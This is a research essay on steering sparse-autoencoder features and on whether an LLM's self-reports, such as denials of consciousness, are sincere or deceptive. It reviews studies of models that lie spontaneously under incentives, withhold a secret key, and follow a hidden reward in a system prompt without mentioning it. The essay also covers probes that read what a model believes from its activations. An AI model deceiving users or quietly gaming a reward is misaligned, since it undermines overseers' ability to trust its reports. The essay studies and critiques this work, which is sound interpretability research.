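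Some of those replies read more like text about deception than attempts to deceive. One was "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness." Another explained that the model was denying awareness because it had been trained to. A model trying to mislead someone about its consciousness would be unlikely to say this, but a feature that makes the model write about pretence could easily produce it. Under suppression, one reply was "Focus on the present state. Yes." Its first sentence comes almost word for word from the prompt.

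This suggests that the features may instead help the model recognise that a prompt has set up a kind of performance, and step outside it. With the features suppressed, the model would carry on in the contemplative voice the prompt invited, and its claim to be conscious would be part of the role. If the model's denials without steering are deceptive, the features should be active while it writes them, but Berg and colleagues don't report whether they are. If the features are inactive, the denials involved no roleplay that suppression could remove.

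Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind*, explain why results like these are hard to interpret. Researchers use "roleplay" for several different ideas, including a model following an instruction to pretend and a model whose every reply is the speech of a simulated character. In the second sense, either honesty or deception can count as roleplay, depending on the character. Berger and Dung doubt that any single internal marker covers all these kinds. The features in Llama may track explicit requests to play a pirate or keep up a cover story, and be unrelated to the assistant character that the model adopts by default.

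Selecting features by their effect instead of their label doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used features from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. The researchers gave a model a secret key and counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the key. They added or subtracted five times a feature's natural activation, and listed it as a deception feature if this flipped the outcome. The list had 112 entries, including some with labels such as "Negation" and "Hide / hidden".

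A feature for negation could reverse an answer without making the model any less honest. Any reply without the key counted as deceptive, so a feature that garbled the text would also have qualified as a deception feature. The study compares its ten most common deception features with 100 random groups of ten, but these groups seem to come from the rest of the same list. If so, the comparison can't show what unrelated features do.

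### Comparisons the steering experiment lacks

The unsteered model's answer was yes in 30% of runs, but this figure seems to come from only ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Suppressing the features clearly raised the rate, but it is much less certain that amplifying them lowered it. The average was already 13% at an amplification strength of 0.1 and hardly changed at higher strengths, as one would expect if amplification had little effect and the ten unsteered runs happened to come out high. The main test had no unsteered runs, so the contrast between 96% under suppression and 16% under amplification may overstate the effect of amplification.

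Berg and colleagues also did not steer with random features, in the appendices or in the paper's second version. This matters because steering with a random feature can nearly eliminate refusals, as described earlier, and a standard denial of consciousness is a similar kind of trained response. In the researchers' favour, all six features moved the answer the same way, which would happen only about once in 32 tries if each were equally likely to move it either way. But they present the six as representative examples from a larger set without saying how they chose them, and features with similar labels may have overlapping directions.

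The experiment also worded the question only so that "yes" meant claiming to be conscious, so it can't separate that claim from a general tendency to say yes. Suppression never produced a claim under the control prompts, but that is weak evidence against such a tendency. Going from 30% to 96% multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 56. If the unsteered model would say yes to a control prompt once in 10,000 runs, multiplying those odds by 56 gives about one in 180, so the most likely result in 60 runs is still zero. Suppression could therefore have pushed the model equally towards "yes" under every prompt, with a visible effect only where its answer was already uncertain. This also weakens the claim that the effect is specific to self-reference.

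A researcher could check by suppressing the features and asking the model "Are you without any conscious experience in this moment?" or "Is a pocket calculator conscious?"

### Less truthful or less capable

The argument depends heavily on the TruthfulQA scores, because they are the only evidence that the features affect honesty on questions other than consciousness. Amplifying the features made the model give fewer truthful answers than suppressing them did, but this doesn't show that the model knew the right answers and chose to give wrong ones.

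The judge model could rate an answer only as truthful or deceptive, so it would probably have rated honest mistakes, evasive replies and garbled sentences as deceptive. General damage to the tested model would also lower the score in nearly every category, so the consistency across 28 categories could reflect either that damage or dishonesty.

Berg and colleagues don't give an unsteered score. In the refusal experiments described earlier, Phi-3 Mini, a far smaller model, scored 65% on TruthfulQA. The two tests may have used different formats, so the scores may not be comparable, but 44% still looks low for Llama 3.3 70B. If its unsteered score is, say, 60%, then suppression made it less truthful too, and it claimed to be conscious when it was less truthful than usual. If the unsteered score is 35%, suppression made it more truthful, and Berg and colleagues' reading becomes more plausible.

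Arithmetic questions would help researchers tell whether amplifying the feature makes the model dishonest or damages it. They could also keep the feature amplified and ask the model to choose the statement that a well-informed liar would avoid. A model that still represents the truth should be able to do this.

### Reading the denials from activations

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, approached the same question without steering. They asked models from three families 51 general questions about conscious experience, in versions about the model itself, language models and humans. They then trained classifiers to detect from the activations whether the model took the true answer to be yes.

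A classifier trained on ordinary questions might just predict the next word, so the researchers included runs in which the system prompt told the model to answer yes to everything or no to everything. They also included questions about knowledge that models are likely to deny having, such as how to assemble firearms. On new questions of this kind, the best classifier put the probability of "yes" close to one when Qwen3-32B denied having knowledge that it probably had. This suggests that the classifier can detect at least some denials that come from training.

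It found no such gap on the consciousness questions. Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of 12% for itself and 97% for humans, and the classifier's figures were 7% and 98%. Two other types of classifier were less stable. When the system prompt told the model to say yes, one classifier's output rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 for questions about the model itself, so that classifier was mostly tracking the reply. The evidence that the denials are sincere therefore depends on one classifier, though it was the most accurate on questions with known answers.

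Kaiser and Enderby also come closest to an independent replication of Berg and colleagues, since they tried a similar self-referential prompt. They tested it on Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly older model:

| Average probability of "yes" | Ordinary prompt | Self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reply, about itself | 22% | 45% |
| Classifier, about itself | 20% | 22% |
| Reply, about humans | 96% | 62% |
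| Classifier, about humans | 98% | 54% |

As Berg and colleagues found, the prompt increased the model's claims about itself. Most of the increase came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states. The classifier's output hardly changed (20% and 22%), which suggests that the prompt affected what the model asserted but not what it believed. However, the prompt also made the model much less sure that humans are conscious, and on that question the classifier's output shifted in the same direction. Either the prompt confused the model or it pushed the activations outside the range in which the classifier works. In both cases, the stable output is weaker evidence of an unchanged belief than it appears to be.

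When the researchers asked the questions in negated form ("Is it true that you are not conscious?"), the self-referential prompt made "yes" less likely. A simple tendency to agree would have made "yes" more likely, so the result counts against that explanation of the prompt's effect. However, Kaiser and Enderby suspect from the models' written reasoning that the prompt may have confused the models here too. The result is not evidence about the effect of steering, which they didn't test.

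They suggest that the two studies can be reconciled if suppressing the features moves the model into a state in which it believes it is conscious, instead of stopping it from lying. The steering would then have changed a belief, but the new belief would not be evidence of what the model believes without steering. Running their classifier while the features are suppressed could help test this. If its output stays low while the model says "Yes. I am", the steering has probably changed only the assertion. If the output rises for the model but not for a calculator, a change of belief becomes more plausible.

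### Claims about an injected thought

Researchers can check a model's claim about itself when they control the fact in question. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced such an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The researcher tells the model that they can inject a "thought" into its activations, does so in some trials, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injected direction is the difference between the activations for a concept and those for neutral text, so it is not an SAE feature. Lindsey counted a trial as a success if the model both reported an injection and named the right concept, and found that some Claude models could do this.

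Naming the injected concept is limited evidence that a model noticed the injection, because steering it towards "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread" whether or not it noticed anything. Lederman and Mahowald therefore scored detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, but named the right concept in at most 14%. It reported no injections in 30 trials without one.

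Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, about 75% were "apple". The others also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. If the model could partly identify the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and that it names the right concept only because steering makes the word more likely.

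Two further experiments support this. Putting the concept's name in the model's earlier reply raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 18 points and detection by up to 11. Stopping the steering before the model began its answer made it name the right concept far less often. At many layers, however, the model was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, so its detection reports gave evidence about itself only in some settings.

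Researchers disagree about whether the effect is general. *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed replication on the same model in which Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates between 4% and 32%. The choice of settings could explain much of this difference. Lederman and Mahowald kept only strengths at which detection peaked at 25% or more, and even then it was close to zero at some layers. A researcher could therefore find almost nothing by trying a few poor combinations of strength and layer, or overstate the model's general performance by selecting the best ones.

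In a related experiment that did use SAE features, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*) steered Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Berg and colleagues used, towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8% of cases, the model broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Nobody had asked it to look for an intervention. The remark doesn't by itself show that the model detected anything in its activations, because the irrelevant words were already in the text it was continuing.

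Researchers can also check a model's claim about itself against its behaviour. In *Interim Research Report*, adding a single steering vector, again not an SAE feature, made a model both choose risky options and describe itself as risk-seeking. The description matched the behaviour, so it was correct in at least that sense. Being conscious doesn't predict any particular choice in the same way, so the interpretation of the Llama experiment depends heavily on what the features do.

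### Steering a model back to honesty

To test whether suppressing deception features makes a model honest, researchers can start with lies they can verify. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that stated a fact and included an incentive to hide it. In some of them, the model made something up without being told to deceive. Luikham then steered the model along a difference-in-means direction for deception, so this experiment didn't use sparse features either.

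Steering away from deception turned 86% of the fabricated answers into honest ones. Using a direction taken from cases where the prompt had told the model to deceive raised the figure to 97%, while six random directions averaged 35%. The first two percentages match 25 and 28 of 29 scenarios. The sample is small, but the gap between these results and the random directions is far too wide to be chance.

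Steering may not account for all of the 35%. Luikham selected scenarios in which the model had fabricated once, and the model might have answered some of them honestly on a second try. Rerunning the same scenarios without steering would show how many.

The experiment also found that directions taken from the last token of the prompt were best for controlling deception. But a classifier applied to that same token predicted whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously with only 53% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

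Glover's *Caught and Corrected* reports a similar result in several models, including Llama 3.3 70B. There, a difference-in-means direction separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92. Adding this direction pushed models towards the truth even when the prompt told them to keep lying.

These directions would allow a better version of the consciousness experiment. A researcher could take one that reliably stops Llama 3.3 70B from lying about facts in the prompt, and check that it also makes the model admit to knowledge that training has taught it to deny, such as how firearms work. They could then ask the model whether it is conscious, using both positive and negated wordings, and repeat everything with random directions. If the honesty direction made the model affirm consciousness and the random ones didn't, that would give real support to the suggestion that its denials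 are a performance. If the model admitted to knowing about firearms but still denied being conscious, the denial would look sincere.

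## When a feature that drives a claim counts as a belief

A feature can pass every control described so far and still affect only what a model says, whereas a belief also guides what the model infers and does. Suppose a clamp makes a chatbot call ibuprofen unsafe in every wording and format, at a strength the feature reaches naturally, and without damaging its other answers. Acquiescence, vocabulary and disruption are then poor explanations for the claim, but the experiment hasn't tested whether the chatbot also reasons and acts as if ibuprofen were unsafe.

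### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for judging whether a representation works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The representation they have in mind is an internal marker of truth, which researchers would read from the activations with a small classifier.

A representation is accurate if what researchers read from it is mostly true on questions that the model ought to get right. It should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth on any list of settled facts. In earlier work, they retested classifiers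 that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

Coherence requires consistent answers on related sentences. If the model represents the cup as being to the right of the dog, it should also represent the dog as being to the left of the cup. The representation should also cover combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, even if no one knows which. But a representation of what most Westerners believe could be coherent, so this criterion is also too weak by itself.

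Uniformity requires a representation of truth to work across subjects. A direction that separates true from false sentences about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities doesn't meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mostly for practical reasons, because if the representation differed for every subject, nobody could use it to read a model's beliefs about a new one. They cite some evidence against uniformity in current models, where the direction that best separates true from false can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

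To meet the use criterion, the model must rely on the representation as one would rely on a belief. In one example, someone is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

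### What a successful clamp tests

If clamping a feature changes what a model claims, that is mainly evidence about how the model uses the feature, and about only one use, stating claims. In the umbrella example, the clamped model would say that umbrellas don't keep people dry, but it might still tell the person to take one.

Clamping a feature gives little evidence about accuracy or coherence, because both depend on the feature's natural activations, which the clamp overwrites. To test them, researchers have to record the unclamped feature's activation on many sentences. If a feature is active on "ibuprofen is unsafe" and just as active on "ibuprofen is not unsafe", or on a crime novel in which someone dies of an ibuprofen overdose, it represents the idea of danger without marking it as true.

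Uniformity doesn't fit most SAE features neatly. It suits a general marker of truth, which should respond to true sentences on any subject, but a feature for the danger of ibuprofen should respond only to that claim. A reasonable substitute is to ask whether the feature plays the same role wherever the claim matters, such as in questions about headaches, shopping and first aid.

Whether a model uses a representation is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, if researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because what the model does also depends on its aims. The umbrella example avoids this problem by stating the aim in the prompt, which says that the person doesn't want to get wet.

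Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, a requirement that no clamp can test. If someone believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant and they aren't, the belief is defective for that reason alone, but there is nothing wrong with imagining it. The standard for the internal states of a model trained only to predict text is how well they predict it, and a false but simple picture of the world could meet that standard. On this argument, such a model has no beliefs even if it represents the world, but later training that rewards truthful answers could give it some.

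If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a feature could count as a belief in a chat model but not in the base model from which the chat model was trained, even if clamping it had identical effects in both. Herrmann and Levinstein would disagree, because they hold that a system's training goal doesn't determine how the system works. For an auditor who wants to predict a model's behaviour, the feature's current role matters more than the training that produced it.

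### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

On many accounts, belief doesn't require any particular internal representation. People successfully attributed beliefs to each other long before anyone could look inside a brain. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a version of this view by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On their version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

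Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such accounts work for people, but they doubt that a language model's behaviour provides enough evidence. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a chatbot can't receive money, and it's unclear whether it would care about it.

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour is more informative than this. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment would turn out. On each case they asked for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. If P is the probability that the model says yes to a decision, their formula is

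ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

where α and β are constants fitted to each question. They inferred z from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt presented the same choice as a bet.

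On this view, Smolin and Wilder's method could be used to test whether a clamp changes a model's degree of belief, though they did not intervene inside the models themselves. Suppose α is 0 and β is 3 for the decision to test a patient. A model whose degree of belief is 0.2 recommends the test 1.5% of the time. A clamp then makes it state a probability of 80%. If its degree of belief has risen to 0.8, it should recommend the test 98.5% of the time. If it still recommends the test 1.5% of the time, the clamp has changed only the probability it states.

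On this view, even if the decisions change too, the feature is one cause of a pattern of behaviour, not the belief itself. Other features could produce the same pattern, so an ablation that changes nothing would not be evidence that the model lacks the belief.

A model could answer all 16 questions consistently because it is playing an alarmist doctor. Beliefs in this sense may also depend on the conversation as much as on the model. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model had written first. Researchers therefore need to compare many separate conversations with and without the clamp.

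### A bridge that the model says is closed

Both views of belief lead to a similar test. After the clamp, the model should draw inferences from the new claim, revise related answers and choose actions that fit that claim, while its unrelated claims stay the same.

Suppose a prompt describes a town with two bridges. The drive from the station to the hospital takes 10 minutes over the North Bridge and 25 minutes over the South Bridge. The prompt doesn't mention any closures. When a researcher clamps one feature, the chatbot says that the North Bridge is closed. The researcher then starts new conversations with the same description and clamp, and asks other questions.

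| Question | The model represents the North Bridge as closed | The clamp promotes the word "closed" | The clamp makes the model avoid the North Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the quickest route to the hospital? | South Bridge | North Bridge | South Bridge |
| How long will the drive take? | 25 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Where can I photograph a bridge with no traffic on it? | North Bridge | No clear preference | South Bridge |
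| Is the South Bridge closed? | No | Yes | No |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |

The route is better evidence than the original claim because the model can give it without using the word "closed". But a clamp that only makes the model avoid mentioning the North Bridge would produce the same route. The question about the photograph helps distinguish belief from avoidance because a closed bridge now suits the user's aim, so a model that believes the North Bridge is closed should recommend it.

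The conversations have to be new because a model may act on a sentence it has just written. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move in a simple game and added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to the suggested move when it had given its original move a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. If the chatbot has already written that the North Bridge is closed, a detour may show only that it is acting on that sentence.

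The researcher should also measure how often the model takes the detour when the prompt states the closure. Suppose the model chooses the South Bridge 5% of the time normally, 90% of the time when the prompt states the closure, and 75% of the time under the clamp. The clamp then reproduces (75 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 82%, of the prompt's effect. Another clamp might make the model output "closed" just as often but raise the share of detours only to 8%, about 4% of the prompt's effect. If the model rarely takes the detour even when the prompt states the closure, it is bad at planning routes, and its failure to detour under the clamp is weak evidence about its beliefs.

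A model that consistently pretended the bridge was closed would still pass every test in the table. On the behavioural view, such thorough pretence is hard to tell apart from belief. Researchers who look for an internal marker of truth could check whether that marker still indicates that the bridge is open.

### Recommendations that follow an edited belief

The closest published experiments change a model's activations without using sparse features. Some count the model's final answer as its action, which weakens the test. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as one citing an encyclopedia for the claim that New York is the capital of France. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and amplifying the representation of one candidate answer during that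 reasoning made the model choose it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. To measure a belief's strength, they inserted activations into a separate prompt, had the model describe them, and counted how often the description contained "Paris" or "New York". For Gemma-3 27B, the median difference between the two rates was 0.45 in favour of Paris, the true answer. Mentioning in the prompt that New York is a city lowered the difference only to 0.34, while asserting that it was the capital lowered it to −0.35, so the measure depends on more than whether the name appears.

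However, the difference was −0.49 when the prompt told the model to treat the user's claim as authoritative and −0.01 when it told the model to trust its own knowledge. Neither instruction provides evidence about France, so the measure seems to track the answer the model is preparing to give at least as much as what the model takes to be true.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the umbrella example. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. An ideal assistant would use Bayes' rule to work out how much the user cares about each of these and recommend accordingly. The researchers studied two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. One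 had learned to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, and the other had learned from the flights users preferred.

To give a model a new belief, such as that the user likes low prices, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged its activations over the 500 conversations in which the ideal assistant would have been most confident of this. They mixed this average equally with the current activations across eight layers and 33 tokens, starting from the user's feedback in the fourth round. They checked whether the next recommendation changed when it should under the new belief and otherwise stayed the same. Their balanced accuracy weights both kinds of case equally, so a model that never changed its answer would score about 0.5.

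The version trained on the ideal assistant scored 0.77 with layers 18 to 25 edited. A random vector of the same length hardly changed the model's answers. This is good evidence that the model uses the information as a belief, because it chooses a suitable option from new flights instead of repeating the belief. The score also penalises changes that the new belief doesn't justify.

The version trained on users' actual choices scored only 0.52 in the editing test, although a classifier could read beliefs from its activations too. When Tsvilodub and colleagues used these decoded beliefs in the ideal assistant's formula to choose flights, the choices matched the ideal recommendation 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model itself. So the model seems to encode information about the user that it doesn't fully use. Inserting the other model's average activations raised this model's editing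 score from 0.52 to 0.61, still well short of 0.77.

In the upper layers, researchers could still decode the belief, but editing it no longer changed the recommendation. By then, the model has probably already used the information to choose a flight, and only a record of it remains. A late-layer feature could therefore track a belief very accurately but have no effect when clamped. Editing a single token in a single layer also had no effect, so ablating one feature at one token could easily miss a belief spread over many tokens.

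The experiment measured what the model recommended but not whether it would also describe the user as someone who likes cheap flights, which is the opposite of the gap an ordinary clamp leaves. Both versions of the model had learned to recommend flights in fine-tuning, so the result covers one consequence of the belief in a familiar task. Someone could run the same test with an SAE feature for price-conscious users, if the dictionary contains one.

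### When a model's actions don't fit its reports

A model's failure to act on a claim doesn't always show that it lacks the belief. Okcu and colleagues had an open model, gpt-oss-20b, play a game on a small text grid in which it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that a wall blocked that direction.

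A chatbot that says a bridge is closed and then sends the user over it could be making the same kind of mistake. But Okcu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and the software picked the model's words partly at random. The examples show that a model's actions can contradict its reports, but they don't measure how often a model ignores something it believes.

They also estimated the mismatch over 3,194 moves, using classifiers to decode where the model took itself to be and its past choices to infer which positions it valued. They then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move given where the model took itself to be. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so its moves fit its decoded beliefs better after reasoning. Those beliefs did not become more precise, as the classifiers' accuracy at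 decoding the exact location fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. In the bridge test, researchers should therefore let the model reason before it gives a route, because an immediate answer may not use information that the model has.

Changing the activations directly had little effect on the moves. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. These edits were meant to change the move, not beliefs about walls or doors, so they don't show what would happen if the model represented a clear path as blocked.

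### Straight pushes through curved representations

Even an edit to the right representation can have side effects if it moves the representation in a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and had it predict the next one. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the bell curve's mean and spread. The researchers treat this prediction as the model's belief about where the numbers come from.

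They varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and the activations lay along a curve. When they pushed the activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700, the predicted mean reached 500 partway, but the predictions became much more spread out. Moving along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the activations for different means lie on a quarter of a circle with a radius of 1. The midpoint of the straight line between its ends is about 0.71 from the centre, so it is not on the circle and doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief about the mean.

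A clamp also moves an activation along a straight line. If a feature represents how long a bridge will stay closed, clamping it could change the model's estimate and also make the model much less certain. A researcher might attribute the lost certainty to a badly chosen feature when the straight path caused it. Sarfati and colleagues didn't use sparse features, and they studied only lists of numbers, so beliefs about bridges or drugs may have a different shape. Still, an unexpected change in a closely related answer is weaker evidence against a belief than it would be if all representations were straight lines.

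### Editing a description of an activation

Anthropic researchers have tried another way to change what a model takes to be true, one that needs no dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. To steer the model, they edited the description, converted both the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation.

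In one experiment, a user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model almost always gives an even number and doesn't mention the reward. Without the code, it always gives an odd number. The researchers edited the descriptions, replacing statements that even numbers earn a reward with statements that they earn a penalty. They then added the resulting vector only at the token that closes the line of code. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

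Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a latent belief about the situation. In another experiment, they edited descriptions of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and about half the resulting couplets changed accordingly. That edit might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". But changing "reward" to "penalty" doesn't name the numbers that the model then gives, so the model has to use the new information to reach a different choice, as a person does when they learn that a bridge is closed and take a detour.

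But the user had asked for an odd number, so the idea of a penalty might just have made the model more careful to follow instructions. Researchers could check this by having the user ask for any number, and penalising odd numbers in some runs and even numbers in others. If the model avoids whichever kind is penalised, greater obedience can't explain its choice. Researchers could also ask the model in a fresh conversation which numbers the code rewards.

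The descriptions are not reliable enough to settle the matter. Their general themes tend to be right, but they often contain false details about the text the model has read. The researchers also report that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

### When a model takes back a steered claim

A model sometimes corrects itself while it is still being steered, as Llama 3.3 70B did when McKenzie and colleagues steered it with SAE features for irrelevant topics. In their main example, the model began to explain probability in terms of body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. Without steering, they found no such restarts in 7,892 trials.

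To find features involved in the recoveries, the researchers paired the model's answers with the right questions and then with the wrong ones, and identified 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from about 185 to 137 recoveries in nearly 4,900 replies per condition. Ablating random features matched for how often and how strongly they were active gave a rate of 4.2%, not clearly different from the original. On 20 new questions, the recovery rate started at 5.0%, and ablating the 26 features reduced it by 30% to 45%.

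The 26 features therefore contribute to the recoveries, but most recoveries still happened without them. About half of the features were more active on irrelevant answers and about half were less active. Some seem to concern the structure of a text or the wording of corrections. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a mechanism that monitors the model's own state.

Reading the irrelevant text seems to be enough to trigger a restart. When the researchers gave the model the beginnings of steered replies with the steering off, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in the matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded with the steering off, compared with about half under steering. The steering apparently made the model worse at noticing and fixing the problem.

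The improvement after the correction is harder to explain. The researchers kept the steering on and scored how relevant the text was to the question. The average was 8.7 when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 when it continued from its own corrections. Relevant text helps the model stay on the subject, but accounts for only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may help more than an ordinary passage does, or the correction may activate other internal processes.

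If a clamped chatbot says that the North Bridge is closed and then writes "wait, that's not right", it may still have believed the claim when it made it, just as people take back things they sincerely believed a moment earlier. The chatbot might have represented the bridge as closed, then revised its view after reading its own sentence next to the description of the town. The experiments by McKenzie and colleagues can't settle this, because they steered the model towards irrelevant topics rather than false claims.

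*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides some evidence about what a model represents when it retracts an answer. The researchers averaged activations separately at the end of correct and incorrect answers, then used these averages to steer three models towards treating an answer as right or wrong. Steering towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, while steering towards "right" made them stand by their answers. The researchers conclude that a model tends to retract an answer only when it internally believes the answer is incorrect.

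If so, a retraction shows that the model represents the claim as false by the time it retracts it, and perhaps already did when it finished writing the claim. It shows less about how the model represented the claim when it began writing it. The steering could also have acted on a general readiness to apologise, in which case the retractions wouldn't depend on a belief about the answer.

The fact that a model never takes back a claim is not good evidence that it believes the claim either. In about 93% of the steered replies in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, the model never restarted its answer, even though many of those replies strayed far from the question. The steering itself also made corrections rarer.

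A researcher could test the bridge case by asking the route and photograph questions in fresh conversations with the same clamp, and separately recording how often the model retracts its claim that the North Bridge is closed. If the model plans around the bridge even though it often retracts the claim, the clamp probably did change what it represented as true, and reading the statement led it to reconsider. If it sends users over the bridge, the retraction probably corrected a sentence the model had never treated as true.
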